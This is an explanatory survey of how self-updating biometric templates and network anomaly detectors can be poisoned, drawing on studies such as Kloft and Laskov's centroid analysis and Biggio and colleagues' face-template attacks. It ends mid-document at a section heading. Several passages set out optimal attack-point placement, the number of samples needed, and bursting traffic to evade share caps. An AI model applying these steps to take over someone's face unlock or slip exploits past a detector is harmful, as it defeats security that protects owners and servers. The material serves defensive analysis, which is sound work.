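# Updating biometric templates and other classifiers in use, and resisting data poisoning

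## Why classifiers update themselves after release, and what poisoning is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as whether a face belongs to a phone's owner or whether an email is spam. Many classifiers do not change after release, but others keep learning in use. A phone adds new scans of its owner's face to the ones it has stored, and a spam filter retrains on the mail received since its last update. Updating keeps the classifier accurate as faces and mail change. It also gives anyone who can supply inputs some influence over what the classifier will accept next. Poisoning is the deliberate abuse of that influence.

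Biometric recognition, which identifies people by their bodies or habits, is the easiest example of this to understand because the stored data concerns one person and the decision is yes or no.

### Templates, scores and thresholds

Face unlock starts with enrolment, in which the owner looks into the camera and the software turns the images into numbers. The phone stores these numbers as the template and compares every later sample with it. Each comparison yields a match score, and the phone unlocks if the score reaches the access threshold.

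In *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) repeatedly photographed volunteers in a studio at a German test centre and ran the pictures through several face matchers. One commercial matcher, which scores each pair of pictures between 0 and 1, gave an average of 0.9885 to two frontal pictures of the same person and 0.0554 to pictures of two different people. If a phone used that matcher with a threshold of 0.755, which the researchers consider realistic outside a studio, it would accept its owner, who scores about 0.99 when looking straight at the camera, and reject a stranger, who scores about 0.06.

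Two rates describe the mistakes. The false accept rate is the share of impostor samples that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine samples that it refuses. At 0.755 the matcher refused none of 41,600 genuine frontal comparisons and accepted 24 of about 6.1 million comparisons between different people, roughly four in a million. All 24 came from identical twins. The picture changes with the camera angle. When the camera looked up at the face from 45 degrees below, as a phone lying on a table might, the false reject rate rose to 17.12%. In most of those failures the software could not build a template from the picture at all; in the rest the score fell short. (Some studies leave out the pictures that the software could not process, and then speak of a false non-match rate.)

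Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. The twins scored 0.9640 against each other on average, so keeping a twin out would take a higher threshold. The phone would then often reject its owner when the camera was far above or below the face, because genuine scores averaged 0.8912 from 45 degrees below and 0.9385 from 45 degrees above. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent, and researchers use it to compare systems with a single figure. Some software reports a distance instead of a score, with small values for similar samples. The threshold is then an acceptance radius, the largest distance from the template at which the system accepts a sample.

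### How fast templates go out of date

With good software, match scores for adult faces seem to fall slowly. Schulz and colleagues followed volunteers, whose average age was about 31, for more than two and a half years. The commercial matcher's scores against each person's first picture had dropped by an average of 0.0093 in the first year and 0.0155 in the third. The gap between a typical genuine score and the threshold is about 0.23, roughly fifteen times the third-year drop. The open-source matchers' scores fell more steeply, and the pictures were taken in a studio, so an ordinary phone has a smaller margin. Even so, scores varied more from day to day than over the whole period.

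Longer spans need older photographs. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, compressed faces into strings of 64 or 128 bits, short enough for a smart card, and measured distance as the number of positions at which two strings differ. They took 566 people whose photographs in a public collection covered at least three different ages, and for each person fitted a straight line

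*d* = *a* + *b* · Δage,

where *d* is the number of differing bits and Δage is the gap in years between two photographs. Ten times *b* is the drift per decade. The median came to 1.357 bits for the 64-bit strings (95% confidence interval 1.109 to 1.658) and 2.571 bits for the 128-bit strings (2.049 to 3.140).

The paper concludes that shorter codes age better at a fixed threshold. That is true if both lengths tolerate the same number of wrong bits, but a longer code normally tolerates proportionally more, and the drift is about 2% of the code per decade at either length. The photographs also come from uncontrolled settings, so differences between cameras and lighting may account for part of the measured drift. Without correction for those differences, the figures support the paper's modest advice to enrol again every five to ten years.

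Face recognition becomes less reliable for children as their enrolment photographs age. For *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024), Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers at Clarkson University in New York photographed 330 children aged 3 to 18 every six months over eight years. With the false accept rate held at 0.1%, the system accepted 98.52% of genuine comparisons up to two years after enrolment, 87.24% after four and a half to six years, and 71.32% after six and a half to eight years. The last figure is imprecise because it is an unweighted average over five age groups, one of which had shrunk to four children, but the rate fell a long way in every group.

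The same university also followed children's irises, with a very different result. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers, 2025) compared later images of 276 children, enrolled between the ages of 4 and 12, with their first images for up to eight and a half years. It used two matchers, the commercial VeriEye and the open-source OpenIris. Between the earliest and latest intervals, the false non-match rate rose from 0.10% to 0.20% with VeriEye and from 0.07% to 0.33% with OpenIris. Nearly all the failures came from 26 children whose eyes were persistently hard to photograph. However, the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same children. At its factory setting, OpenIris rejected 2.65% of genuine comparisons, about nine times as many as at the tuned threshold.

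For OpenIris, the study attributes even this small decline to ageing, with an effect of about half a standard deviation over eight years. For VeriEye, it attributes the decline to development, because the youngest children fidgeted and squinted at enrolment and their first images were poor. These explanations are hard to separate, since a child's age at enrolment, age at the later test and the time between them are almost perfectly correlated, and the paper acknowledges that no model can cleanly estimate all three effects at once. The study also ranks image quality and pupil size above elapsed time. However, its largest figure for pupil size, 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations, compares a perfect match in pupil size with a total mismatch that no real pair of eyes would show. On a common scale, the effects of pupil size and time are nearly equal. Even with these uncertainties, the right remedy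 for a poor first image is one better image taken at a later age, not a template that keeps changing for years.

The need for updates depends on the trait. It is slight for irises, modest for adult faces and large for growing children. Typing rhythm and other habits tend to change faster than bodies do. Scratches, suntan, new glasses and new beards can also make a template unrepresentative within weeks, as Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019) point out in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*. Nobody can capture all of these changes at enrolment, and users find repeated enrolment tedious and intrusive.

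### The parts of an update policy

Instead of enrolling users repeatedly, a system can learn from the samples they supply anyway when they use it. *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023) surveys such methods and sorts them by the criterion for adding a sample, by timing (at once or in batches), by how they select among candidates, and by whether anyone supervises the process. A designer who expects attackers has a somewhat different set of decisions to make.

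An updating system must first determine which new samples may change the template. In self-update, the classifier adds a sample on the basis of its own acceptance, with no outside check. In confirmed update, it adds a sample only after the user supplies a second factor, such as a passcode. Self-update therefore relies on the same judgement that it is about to alter. Confirmed update adds outside evidence, but that evidence is imperfect because someone who knows the passcode may not be the person whose face the template describes. Either kind can also require a sample to reach an update threshold, a match score that can be stricter than the one needed for access.

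How much a new sample can change the template depends largely on whether it replaces an old one. With an infinite window, the system keeps every past sample, so new samples change the template less and less. With a finite window, it keeps a fixed number of samples and replaces old ones with new ones. A finite window tracks a changing face better but loses the original face sooner. Designers can limit this loss with an anchor, which is original enrolment data that updates can never replace.

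A retention limit may also delete added data after a set number of uses or a set time, so a bad sample does damage only until then, unless someone renews it. Finally, a phone that stores added samples separately from the enrolment data can delete them and return to the original template. If the phone has instead blended all the data into one average and discarded the individual samples, the owner can undo a change only by enrolling again.

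### The argument for self-update

*Adaptive biometric systems that can improve with use* (Roli, Didaci and Marcialis, 2008) made the original case for self-update. Enrolment yields only a few samples with a known owner, while daily use yields many unlabelled ones, and a system that could use these would improve without extra effort from its users. But some of the unlabelled samples may come from impostors. To limit this risk, *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Marcialis, Didaci and colleagues, 2012) defended a very conservative update threshold, the zero-false-accept point, at which no impostor in the data used to set it would have passed.

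Samples that close to the template each add little new information, but a series of them can let the system follow a large change. *Analysis of unsupervised template update in biometric recognition systems* (Roli, 2014) explains this effect through path-based clustering, in which two distant samples belong together if a chain of close neighbours connects them. Suppose the owner's enrolled face is at 0 on a number line, the acceptance radius is 2, and a sample changes the template only if it lies within 1 of a stored sample. Over the years the owner's face moves to 4, too far from the enrolment data to be accepted. If the owner unlocks the phone regularly, however, scans arrive at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. Each is within 1 of the last, so the phone can add them all with little risk at any step. If the owner puts the phone away for long enough, the next scan will be more than 1 from every stored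 sample and will not update the template.

The simplest version has done less well in experiments. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems Still Necessary?*, tested it on 46 people who had posted daily photographs of themselves, some for as long as twelve years. They used each person's first five pictures as the template and split the rest into nine batches, updating on one batch and then measuring errors on the next. With FaceNet, a neural network that turns faces into numerical features, the average equal error rate was 2.54% without updates. Plain self-update, which adds every sample that passes the update threshold, raised it to 2.70%. A version that kept only the five samples nearest the centre of each person's cluster lowered it to 0.62%.

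The difference between 2.54% and 2.70% is too small to mean much, given how the results varied between batches. Plain self-update did not help, and the share of other people's pictures in the templates kept rising. This was not a strict test of the original argument, though, because the update threshold corresponded to a false accept rate of 1%, well above zero. The large gain came from discarding samples, which suggests that an update policy's rules for removing samples deserve as much attention as its rules for adding them.

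Orrù and colleagues warned in 2019 that impostors get in despite a strict update threshold. As a template gathers more varied samples, somebody else's face is more likely to match one of them. They gave this risk as one reason why, to their knowledge, no real face verification product had adopted self-update. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) contradicts them about the products, citing Apple's Face ID, which can add a scan of sufficient quality after a successful match.

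### Poisoning

The impostors in these experiments were all accidental. Poisoning means deliberately supplying inputs that a classifier will learn from, so that its later decisions change. It exploits the same chain of small steps that makes self-update work.

On the same number line, the owner's face now stays at 0, and the attacker's face lies at 5, far outside the acceptance radius of 2. The attacker manages to present samples at 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6. Each lies within 1 of the one before, so the phone stores all four. The attacker's undisguised face is now only 1.4 from the nearest stored sample, so the phone opens. If the phone keeps only the latest four samples, two more at 4.5 and 5 push out everything below 2.7, and the phone no longer opens for its owner.

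In an early attack on a self-updating face system, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues distinguished between impersonating a client and denying the client access. The attacker acceptance rate measures impersonation. It is the share of one attacker's own, undisguised samples that the system accepts as the client's. The ordinary false accept rate would barely change. If a test uses a thousand impostors with equal numbers of samples, and the system goes from always rejecting one of them to always accepting that one, the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point. The client's false reject rate measures denial of access.

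The two aims also call for different defences. In the toy example, an anchor at 0 would have kept the phone open to its owner but would not have kept the attacker out. An attack's success also depends heavily on the attack share ν, the fraction of the update data that the attacker supplies. In the example ν was 1, because the owner did not use the phone during the attack. An owner who unlocks the phone fifty times a day fills a finite window with genuine samples, which forces the attacker to work faster or more often.

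Poisoning is different from fooling a fixed classifier once. Someone who unlocks a phone with a mask needs the mask again the next time. *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues) treats face spoofing and the compromise of templates as separate attacks with separate countermeasures. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) points out that after a successful poisoning, the attacker needs no fake trait. One attack can still combine the two, since the attacker may use a disguise to produce the in-between samples.

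Direct tampering with stored data is also different from poisoning. An intruder who can write to the phone's memory could replace the template, and ordinary computer security measures, such as encryption and protected hardware, defend against this. They offer no help against poisoning, in which the attacker's input comes through the camera and every component works as designed.

Attackers can also poison the data on which developers first train the underlying network. This happens before release and can affect every user of the product. Poisoning a template, by contrast, alters one person's reference data and leaves the network unchanged. The distinction is less clear for spam filters, because updating a filter retrains the model, possibly for many users at once. Even then, the attacker's material arrives after release, through the channel the filter uses to stay up to date.

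## Network anomaly detectors and the mathematics of update windows

The attacker on the number line needed only four samples because the phone compared each new scan with the nearest stored one, so each accepted sample extended the accepted region by a full step. Many classifiers instead compare new inputs with the average of the stored data. One sample barely moves an average, and simple algebra gives the number of samples an attacker needs to move it a given distance. The algebra comes from research on network anomaly detectors, programs that learn what ordinary traffic to a server looks like and raise an alarm when a message differs too much from it.

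### A detector that stores an average

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyses one of the simplest network anomaly detectors. The detector turns each message into a point *x* in a high-dimensional space and stores the mean *c* of *n* past points. It accepts a new point whose distance from *c* is at most *r*, the acceptance radius, and raises an alarm otherwise. An alarm over a harmless message is a false alarm, the network counterpart of a false reject.

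The detector uses self-update, adding every point it accepts to the mean and discarding the rest. With an infinite window, a new point *x* joins the *n* already stored and moves the mean *c* by (*x* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). With a finite window, it replaces an old point *x*<sub>old</sub> and moves the mean by (*x* − *x*<sub>old</sub>)/*n*. The radius stays fixed because attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted itself.

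The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious message, called the target. He can send messages but cannot edit or delete what the detector has stored. He also knows the algorithm, the stored data and the current mean. Assuming this much knowledge is reasonable because anyone who eavesdrops on the same server sees roughly the same traffic as the detector, and a guarantee that holds against an attacker with this knowledge also holds against one who knows less.

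### The best attack

Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress as the displacement *D*, the distance the mean has moved towards the target, in units of the acceptance radius, because only movement in that direction helps the attacker. The detector averages in only points within the acceptance radius, and points at the edge pull the mean furthest. The best attack point therefore lies exactly one radius from the current mean, on the line to the target. Once the detector has averaged that point in, the accepted region shifts slightly towards the target, so the next attack point can lie slightly further out.

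Under an infinite window, the first attack point is one of *n* + 1 stored points and moves the mean by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius. The next moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Solving for *i* shows that the attacker needs at least *n*(*e*<sup>*D*</sup> − 1) points, so his effort grows exponentially with the distance. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph first obtained this result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof.

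Under a finite window, the hundredth attack point counts as much as the first. Each moves the mean by 1/*n* of a radius, and

*D* = *i*/*n*.

Suppose the detector starts with ten points and the target lies two radii outside the accepted region, so the mean has to move by two radii. The infinite window requires at least 10(*e*² − 1), or about 64 points (adding up the series exactly gives 68). The finite window requires 20. If the target lies five radii outside, the infinite window requires at least 1,475 points and the finite window requires 50.

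An infinite window is safer but less useful because a detector with a long history responds slowly to any change in traffic, whether genuine or caused by an attacker. Kloft and Laskov conclude that keeping all past data defeats the purpose of updating, and suggest a large finite window as a compromise. Making the window ten times as large means the attack needs ten times as many points, but it also slows adaptation to genuine change by the same factor.

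### Which old point to drop

Two rules for dropping points from a finite window let the attack progress at the same average rate. The formula *D* = *i*/*n* is exact for a detector that removes a copy of the current mean, a rule called average-out. This rule is also practical because the detector needs to store only the mean. If the detector drops a random point instead, the formula holds on average, because a randomly chosen stored point lies, on average, at the mean.

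Most people would understand a finite window to mean one that drops the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov say only that the same pessimistic conclusion applies to this rule, but a short calculation shows that the rule is worse. It first discards the original points, which slow the mean's movement. In the example, if the ten original points all lie close to the original mean, 13 attack points suffice instead of 20. Once the window contains only attack points, the mean sits halfway back along the attacker's trail, and he gains about two radii per window instead of one.

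The most promising rule is nearest-out, which drops the stored point closest to the new one. This should keep the stored points spread out, and an attacker who keeps adding points in one place should only replace his own. To beat this rule, the attacker considers the cell around each stored point, which is the region closer to that point than to any other stored point. In each cell, he finds the point that would move the mean furthest towards the target and still be accepted by the detector. He then adds the best of these points.

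The attacker also has to replace any stored point whose cell is about to move entirely outside the accepted region. Once the cell is outside, no new point can replace the stored one, so it stays permanently and slows the attack.

Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with 100 stored points in 2 to 100 dimensions, adding 500 attack points each time. The attack progressed linearly in every case. With few dimensions, it moved about as slowly as under an infinite window, but it sped up as the number of dimensions rose, until nearest-out was less secure than average-out.

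The reason follows from a rough argument about volumes in the first version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010). If *n* equal cells fill a ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions, each cell has a radius of about *r* · *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, and an attack point can shift one stored point by roughly that much. With 100 points, the cell radius is a tenth of *r* in two dimensions, about three quarters of *r* in sixteen and 95% of *r* in a hundred. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away, so replacing it moves the mean almost as much as replacing any other point. Network messages, like faces, take many dimensions to describe.

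### A cap on the attack share

So far the attacker has supplied all the data. A server in use also receives genuine messages, and these pull the mean back. Suppose that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability *ν*, the attack share, and that genuine points lie on average at the original mean. Under average-out, an attack point increases the displacement by 1/*n*, and a genuine point reduces it on average by *D*/*n*. The expected change at each step is

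*ν*/*n* − (1 − *ν*)*D*/*n*.

The further the mean has moved, the harder genuine points pull it back. The two effects balance when *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*), and the expected displacement approaches this value without ever passing it. In full,

E(*D*) = [1 − (1 − (1 − *ν*)/*n*)<sup>*i*</sup>] · *ν*/(1 − *ν*),

where *i* now counts every arriving point, genuine ones included.

The window size *n* affects only the term in square brackets, which describes how quickly the mean approaches the ceiling. A larger window slows this approach, but the ceiling depends only on the attack share. An attacker with 5% of the data can move the mean by up to 0.053 radii, one with 20% by up to a quarter of a radius, and one with half by up to a full radius. To move it by two radii, he needs more than two thirds. Kloft and Laskov regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one, since an attacker below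 the critical share fails however long he continues. The attacks on face templates in the next section use the same bounds.

The guarantee applies to the average over many possible runs. With a large window, single runs differ little from that average. In a simulation with 100,000 stored points and an attack share of 5%, the displacement closely followed the predicted curve. Runs with small windows vary more. For ten stored points and an attack share of one half, the paper's formula for the variance allows a standard deviation of about half a radius around the ceiling of one radius, so an attacker could wait for a run that exceeds the ceiling.

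The two-thirds figure has a larger problem. Its derivation assumes that the detector keeps learning from every genuine point, including those that now fall outside the accepted region, but a self-updating detector does not learn from points it rejects. If all genuine messages sat exactly at the original mean, the detector would reject every one of them as soon as the displacement passed one radius. Nothing would then pull the mean back, and the attacker could move it as far as he liked. A share just above one half would be enough, and an even smaller one if the genuine messages were more spread out. The ceiling is therefore reliable only while the detector still accepts nearly all genuine traffic.

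### Stopping when false alarms rise

Kloft and Laskov turn this weakness into a warning signal. As the accepted region moves away from the genuine data, false alarms increase. Their remedy is to set a limit *α* on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds *α*, the detector returns to a known safe state and stops updating for a time. An attacker can then continue only while almost all genuine points still count, and the expected displacement stays below

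[*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)].

With *α* = 0, this equals the earlier ceiling. Tolerating a few false alarms raises the ceiling only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.063 radii with an attack share of 5% and a limit of 1%. The proof also requires the genuine data to be symmetric around the original mean along the attack direction, so that a reset does not itself help the attacker.

The false alarm rate is hard to measure because the detector cannot tell by itself which of the messages it flags are harmless. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov used a separate set of requests known to be harmless. For real systems, they suggest collecting new data for a period, such as 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence.

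A reference set of harmless requests works much like an anchor and goes out of date in the same way. If genuine traffic changes and the detector follows it correctly, the old reference requests begin to look abnormal and the safeguard blocks a legitimate update. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that a very low limit would keep updates almost permanently switched off. An attacker could also trigger the safeguard on purpose to stop the detector from adapting. Kloft and Laskov's analysis does not cover attacks that aim to cause false alarms.

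### The test on web traffic

For their experiments, Kloft and Laskov sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 web requests collected over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST, a German research institute. They also used 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, and adjusted them to resemble the ordinary requests. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. There are nearly 17 million possible sequences, but about 250 combined features captured 99% of the variation.

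They first gave the attacker full control of the data and tested nearest-out with 250 stored requests. The attacker had to construct real requests rather than place points freely in space. He joined pieces of genuine requests in suitable proportions and hid the result where a server would ignore it, for instance in the body of a request type that does not need one. With these workarounds, the attack progressed at about half the speed given by the average-out formula. All 20 exploits still got through after he had sent between 5 and about 88 messages, equal to between 2% and 35% of the number of stored requests.

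The targets were much closer than the two radii of the worked example. With 1,000 requests used to set the mean, the nearest exploit lay 0.058 radii outside the accepted region and the furthest 0.179. At such distances ln(1 + *i*/*n*) and *i*/*n* are nearly equal, so reaching the furthest exploit would take 196 attack points with the infinite window and 179 with the finite one. On these data, the exponential protection of the infinite window adds almost no protection over the finite one, because it takes effect only for distant targets.

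The attack-share bound is more useful here. To achieve a displacement *D*, the attacker needs at least a *D*/(1 + *D*) share of the traffic, which ranges from 5.5% for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the furthest. The paper's summary gives a looser range than its table, "from 5 to 20 percent". Generating 15% of all traffic might be very difficult on a busy public site but take only a few messages an hour on a small one.

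Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks on average-out with different attack shares. For the furthest exploit, which targets a Microsoft web server, the predicted critical share was 0.152. The attack failed at 0.14 and succeeded at 0.16. For the nearest exploit, with a predicted share of 0.055, it failed at 0.045 and succeeded at 0.06. These results agree closely with the predictions. The prediction of 0.152 ignores the permitted false alarms, but allowing for a limit of 0.5% only lowers it to about 0.148, which is still between the two tested values. At an attack share of 0.16, the formula predicts that a successful attack would take about 3,400 messages in total, roughly a quarter of a day's traffic at the institute.

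The 0.5% limit came from a further test, in which the researchers ran 10,000 steps of the attack at various shares and recorded the highest false alarm rate on 500 harmless requests. The limit suited this setting, but it is hard to apply precisely with so few requests, since a third false alarm would exceed it.

### Drift, bursts and other gaps in the model

The experiment confirms the mathematics under the conditions the mathematics assumes. The simulated server drew its genuine messages repeatedly from the same 500 recorded requests, so genuine traffic could not drift the way real traffic does. Without the false-alarm safeguard, the effect of drift is easy to work out because the equation is linear. The mean follows the genuine data with a delay, and the attacker can push it at most *ν*/(1 − *ν*) radii from that moving position. If traffic drifts towards the target, the attacker has less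 distance to push the mean. With the safeguard in place, drift may halt the updates.

The model also assumes that attack points are evenly mixed with genuine ones. An attacker who can choose when to send his messages would do better to send them all at once, when nobody else is using the server. His share is then 100%, and the plain *i*/*n* formula applies. With 1,000 stored requests, the furthest exploit takes 179 messages in a row, or about 1.2% of the institute's average daily traffic. A rule that kept every sender below 10% of each day's messages would permit this, although the theory predicts that the attack fails at a 10% share. A cap on the attack share therefore has to hold over stretches much shorter than the window, or the detector has to collect new data before learning from it in random order.

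Two further assumptions are that the detector starts from clean data and that the designer knows what share of the traffic, *ν*, an attacker could control. Kloft and Laskov say that a realistic *ν* depends on the application, and warn that limiting the attacker's traffic is not enough protection by itself.

The results also apply only to detectors that store a mean. *D* = *i*/*n* depends on how the mean responds to one more point, and other detectors respond differently. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the smallest number of poison samples an attacker would need against three other kinds of detector and compares the estimates with results on standard test data. Two of these kinds measure how densely points cluster, and the third draws a boundary around the normal data.

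### Slow poisoning between retrainings

Some detectors learn in batches instead of point by point. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied the poisoning of a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between smaller networks. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns in which traffic on many links normally rises and falls together. It treats traffic that these patterns don't explain as a residue, and raises an alarm when the residue is large. Operators retrain the detector at intervals on recent traffic.

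An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra, irregular traffic along it. The analysis finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so it may include the extra variation in the normal pattern, and the later flood then leaves little residue. As in the number-line attack, the attacker can also proceed in steps, sending a small addition before the first retraining and a larger one before each later retraining, because each new model treats the previous period's traffic as normal.

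Rubinstein and colleagues developed a defence based on robust statistics. Ordinary principal component analysis squares each deviation when it measures variation, so a few large surges can dominate. Robust measures of spread limit the weight of such surges, so an attacker has to contaminate a much larger part of the data to skew the model. Similarly, the acceptance radius in the mean-based detector limits how much any single point can contribute. Neither defence restricts the number of points an attacker sends, so a cap on the attack share is still needed.

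Cretu and colleagues proposed another defence in 2008 and later extended it to detectors that keep learning. It trains many small models on separate portions of the data and discards any message that some of them classify as abnormal. This removes accidental contamination well, but Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the small models can construct messages that all of them accept, and use those messages to poison the next model.

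### Certificates against attackers who adapt

Kloft and Laskov derived their upper limit by hand for one detector. A certificate is a similar limit that a computer calculates for a given learning algorithm, and it holds for every attack within stated rules. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates approximate limits for learners that remove outliers and then fit a model to the remaining data. It pairs each limit with an attack that nearly reaches it, so a defender can see the gap between the two.

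Their attacker corrupts a data set once, before training, whereas someone attacking a classifier that keeps updating can watch how it responds and choose the next input accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, offer what they believe to be the first general method for certifying learners against this kind of attacker. As in Kloft and Laskov's model, each arriving point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. The attacker sees everything that has happened so far and can pick any point from an allowed set. The certificate is an upper bound on the average harm the attacker can cause in the long run.

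The central theorem limits the long-run average harm an attack can do. The defender chooses a function *λ* that assigns a number to every possible state of the classifier. Suppose that in every state, and for every allowed attack point, the present harm plus the expected change in *λ* is at most *C*. Over a long period, the changes in *λ* add up to the difference between its last and first values, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps. The average harm can therefore be no more than *C*. Any choice of *λ* gives a valid limit, but some choices give tighter limits than others.

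Kloft and Laskov's limit is a convenient test of the theorem. Suppose the harm is the displacement *D*, and *λ* = *nD*/(1 − *ν*). The expected change in *D* at each step was *ν*/*n* − (1 − *ν*)*D*/*n*, so the expected change in *λ* is *ν*/(1 − *ν*) − *D*. Adding the present harm *D* gives *ν*/(1 − *ν*), the same limit as before. For harder cases, Bose and colleagues restrict *λ* to quadratic functions and use an optimisation program to search for the best one.

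They worked this out for two kinds of learner. One estimates a mean, much like the network detector, but its allowed attack points lie within a fixed distance of the true mean instead of the current estimate. With this fixed gate, the attacker's points can pull the estimate by at most *ν* radii on average, compared with *ν*/(1 − *ν*) for a gate that follows the estimate. The two bounds are close at an attack share of 15% (0.15 and 0.18 radii) but far apart at two thirds (0.67 and 2). Even an attacker who supplies all the data cannot move the estimate by more than one radius if the gate is fixed. A fixed gate also shuts out genuine data that drifts too far, so it suits classifiers whose inputs change within known limits.

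They tried to defend this learner by adding random noise to every update. In simulations with 20 dimensions, they report a much smaller error with the noise than without it. That gain is hard to reconcile with their model. If the attacker always pushes in the same direction, noise that averages to zero leaves the average displacement unchanged and adds scatter, so the noise can only increase the error. The noise may have confused the simulated attacker, who reacts to the current estimate, but that doesn't show it would hinder an attacker who ignores it.

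The tests on classifiers are more convincing. They used linear classifiers, which add up the weighted features of an input and choose between two categories according to the total. The defence is regularisation, which shrinks the weights a little at every update and so stops the effect of poisoned data from accumulating without limit. Bose and colleagues tested it on three standard image collections, with attackers supplying 1% to 5% of the data. They chose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation on related tasks, such as telling a handwritten 4 from a 9, and then tested the settings on another, telling a 1 from a 7, because designers seldom know in advance what data a classifier will meet.

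They attacked the classifiers in three ways. Two used the current weights to calculate a damaging input, and the third reversed the label of a genuine one. The measured harm always stayed below the certificate, as it should if the certificate is valid, but a better attack might come closer to the limit. In another test, on human ratings of language models' answers, badly chosen settings produced both a high certificate and high measured harm, while settings chosen with the help of the certificate lowered both. So the calculation can help a designer choose between update policies even where the limit is loose.

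The method does not yet extend to deep neural networks, which Bose and colleagues leave to future work, so it cannot certify a whole face recognition system. Like the earlier bounds, it assumes that the genuine data come from one unchanging distribution. In the image experiments, the attacker wanted to make the classifier worse on ordinary inputs, whereas someone who poisons a face template or a network detector usually wants only one particular input accepted. A low average error can hide such an attack, just as a low false accept rate can. The framework lets the designer measure harm on a chosen set of target inputs instead, but the image experiments did not do this.

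## The first attacks on self-updating face recognition

An attacker can shift an averaged face template with the same series of steps that shifts the average in a network detector. In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues at the University of Cagliari in Italy simulated this in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, applying Kloft and Laskov's best attack to a face verification system. To their knowledge, nobody had pointed out this weakness in biometric systems before. The system used the very strict update threshold that Marcialis and colleagues had defended in their case for self-update, published the same year, so the result bears directly on that case.

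### A template made of average faces

The system described faces with principal component analysis, which the backbone-network detector applied to traffic. The software treats each picture as a long list of pixel brightnesses, subtracts the average face, and finds the few directions in which faces differ most. A face then becomes a short list of positions along those directions. Each person's template was the average of their enrolment pictures in this form. A new picture at distance *d* from the template received the score 1/(1 + *d*), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

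Biggio and colleagues photographed 40 people with an ordinary webcam, 60 times each, in two sessions about two weeks apart. Lighting and expressions varied. For each person they picked 10 pictures at random for the template, 10 for setting thresholds and 40 for testing. They set each person's access threshold at a false accept rate of 1% and the update threshold at 0%.

The system was weak even without an attacker. It accepted impostors at about the intended rate of 1%, but it rejected several legitimate users more than half the time.

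As in the network attack, the attacker knows the stored template, the thresholds and the update rule, and places each picture on the line to his own template, as far along as the update threshold allows. If *θ* is the update threshold, that distance is

*r* = 1/*θ* − 1,

which is the acceptance radius for updates, or update radius for short. If the two people's templates are a distance *L* apart, the displacement *D* in Kloft and Laskov's formulas is *L*/*r*. A complete takeover therefore requires *n* · *L*/*r* pictures with a finite window of *n* pictures, and at least *n*(*e*<sup>*L*/*r*</sup> − 1) with an infinite one.

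The formula printed in the paper divides *L* by the threshold *θ* instead of the radius *r*, which gives impossible answers. If *L* is 0.1, *θ* is 0.95 and *n* is 10, the radius is about 0.053 and the attacker needs 19 pictures, but the printed formula gives 1.05. The measured results fit the corrected formula.

### Ten to twenty pictures

Biggio and colleagues ran the attack for all 1,560 combinations of attacker and victim. For the finite window, they used the average-out rule with *n* = 10. Most takeovers took 10 to 20 attack pictures, so the two templates were typically between one and two update radii apart.

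An attacker can get in before he has completely taken over the template. The access threshold was looser than the update threshold, and his face varies from picture to picture, so some of his pictures match a template that has moved only part of the way towards his face. The attacker acceptance rate rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after 5 attack pictures, and was close to 50% for most victims after 10. Each figure is an average over 39 attackers for one victim, so a rate of 15% could mean that a few attackers got in almost every time and the rest almost never.

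Biggio and colleagues doubted that an attacker could often make more than 10 attempts without getting caught, so the early results matter most. After 5 pictures, the victims' false reject rates had barely changed, so a victim would have had no reason to suspect anything. After 10, those rates had risen considerably for most victims, and the system accepted the attacker more readily than the victim.

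The infinite window made a complete takeover much slower. At distances of one to two update radii, the formula gives a minimum of 17 to 64 pictures, instead of 10 to 20 with the finite window. But the infinite window slowed the attack less at the start, when protection matters most. Five pictures move the template by 0.39 update radii under the infinite window and 0.5 under the finite one, while ten pictures move it by 0.67 and 1, respectively. In the experiments, the attacker was still accepted significantly more often after a few pictures.

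When the researchers built the templates from 5 pictures instead of 10, attacks needed half as many pictures under either policy and reached almost the same acceptance rates as they progressed. Enrolling with more pictures therefore slows an attack, but only in proportion to the number of pictures enrolled.

### How the attack passed a threshold that owners failed

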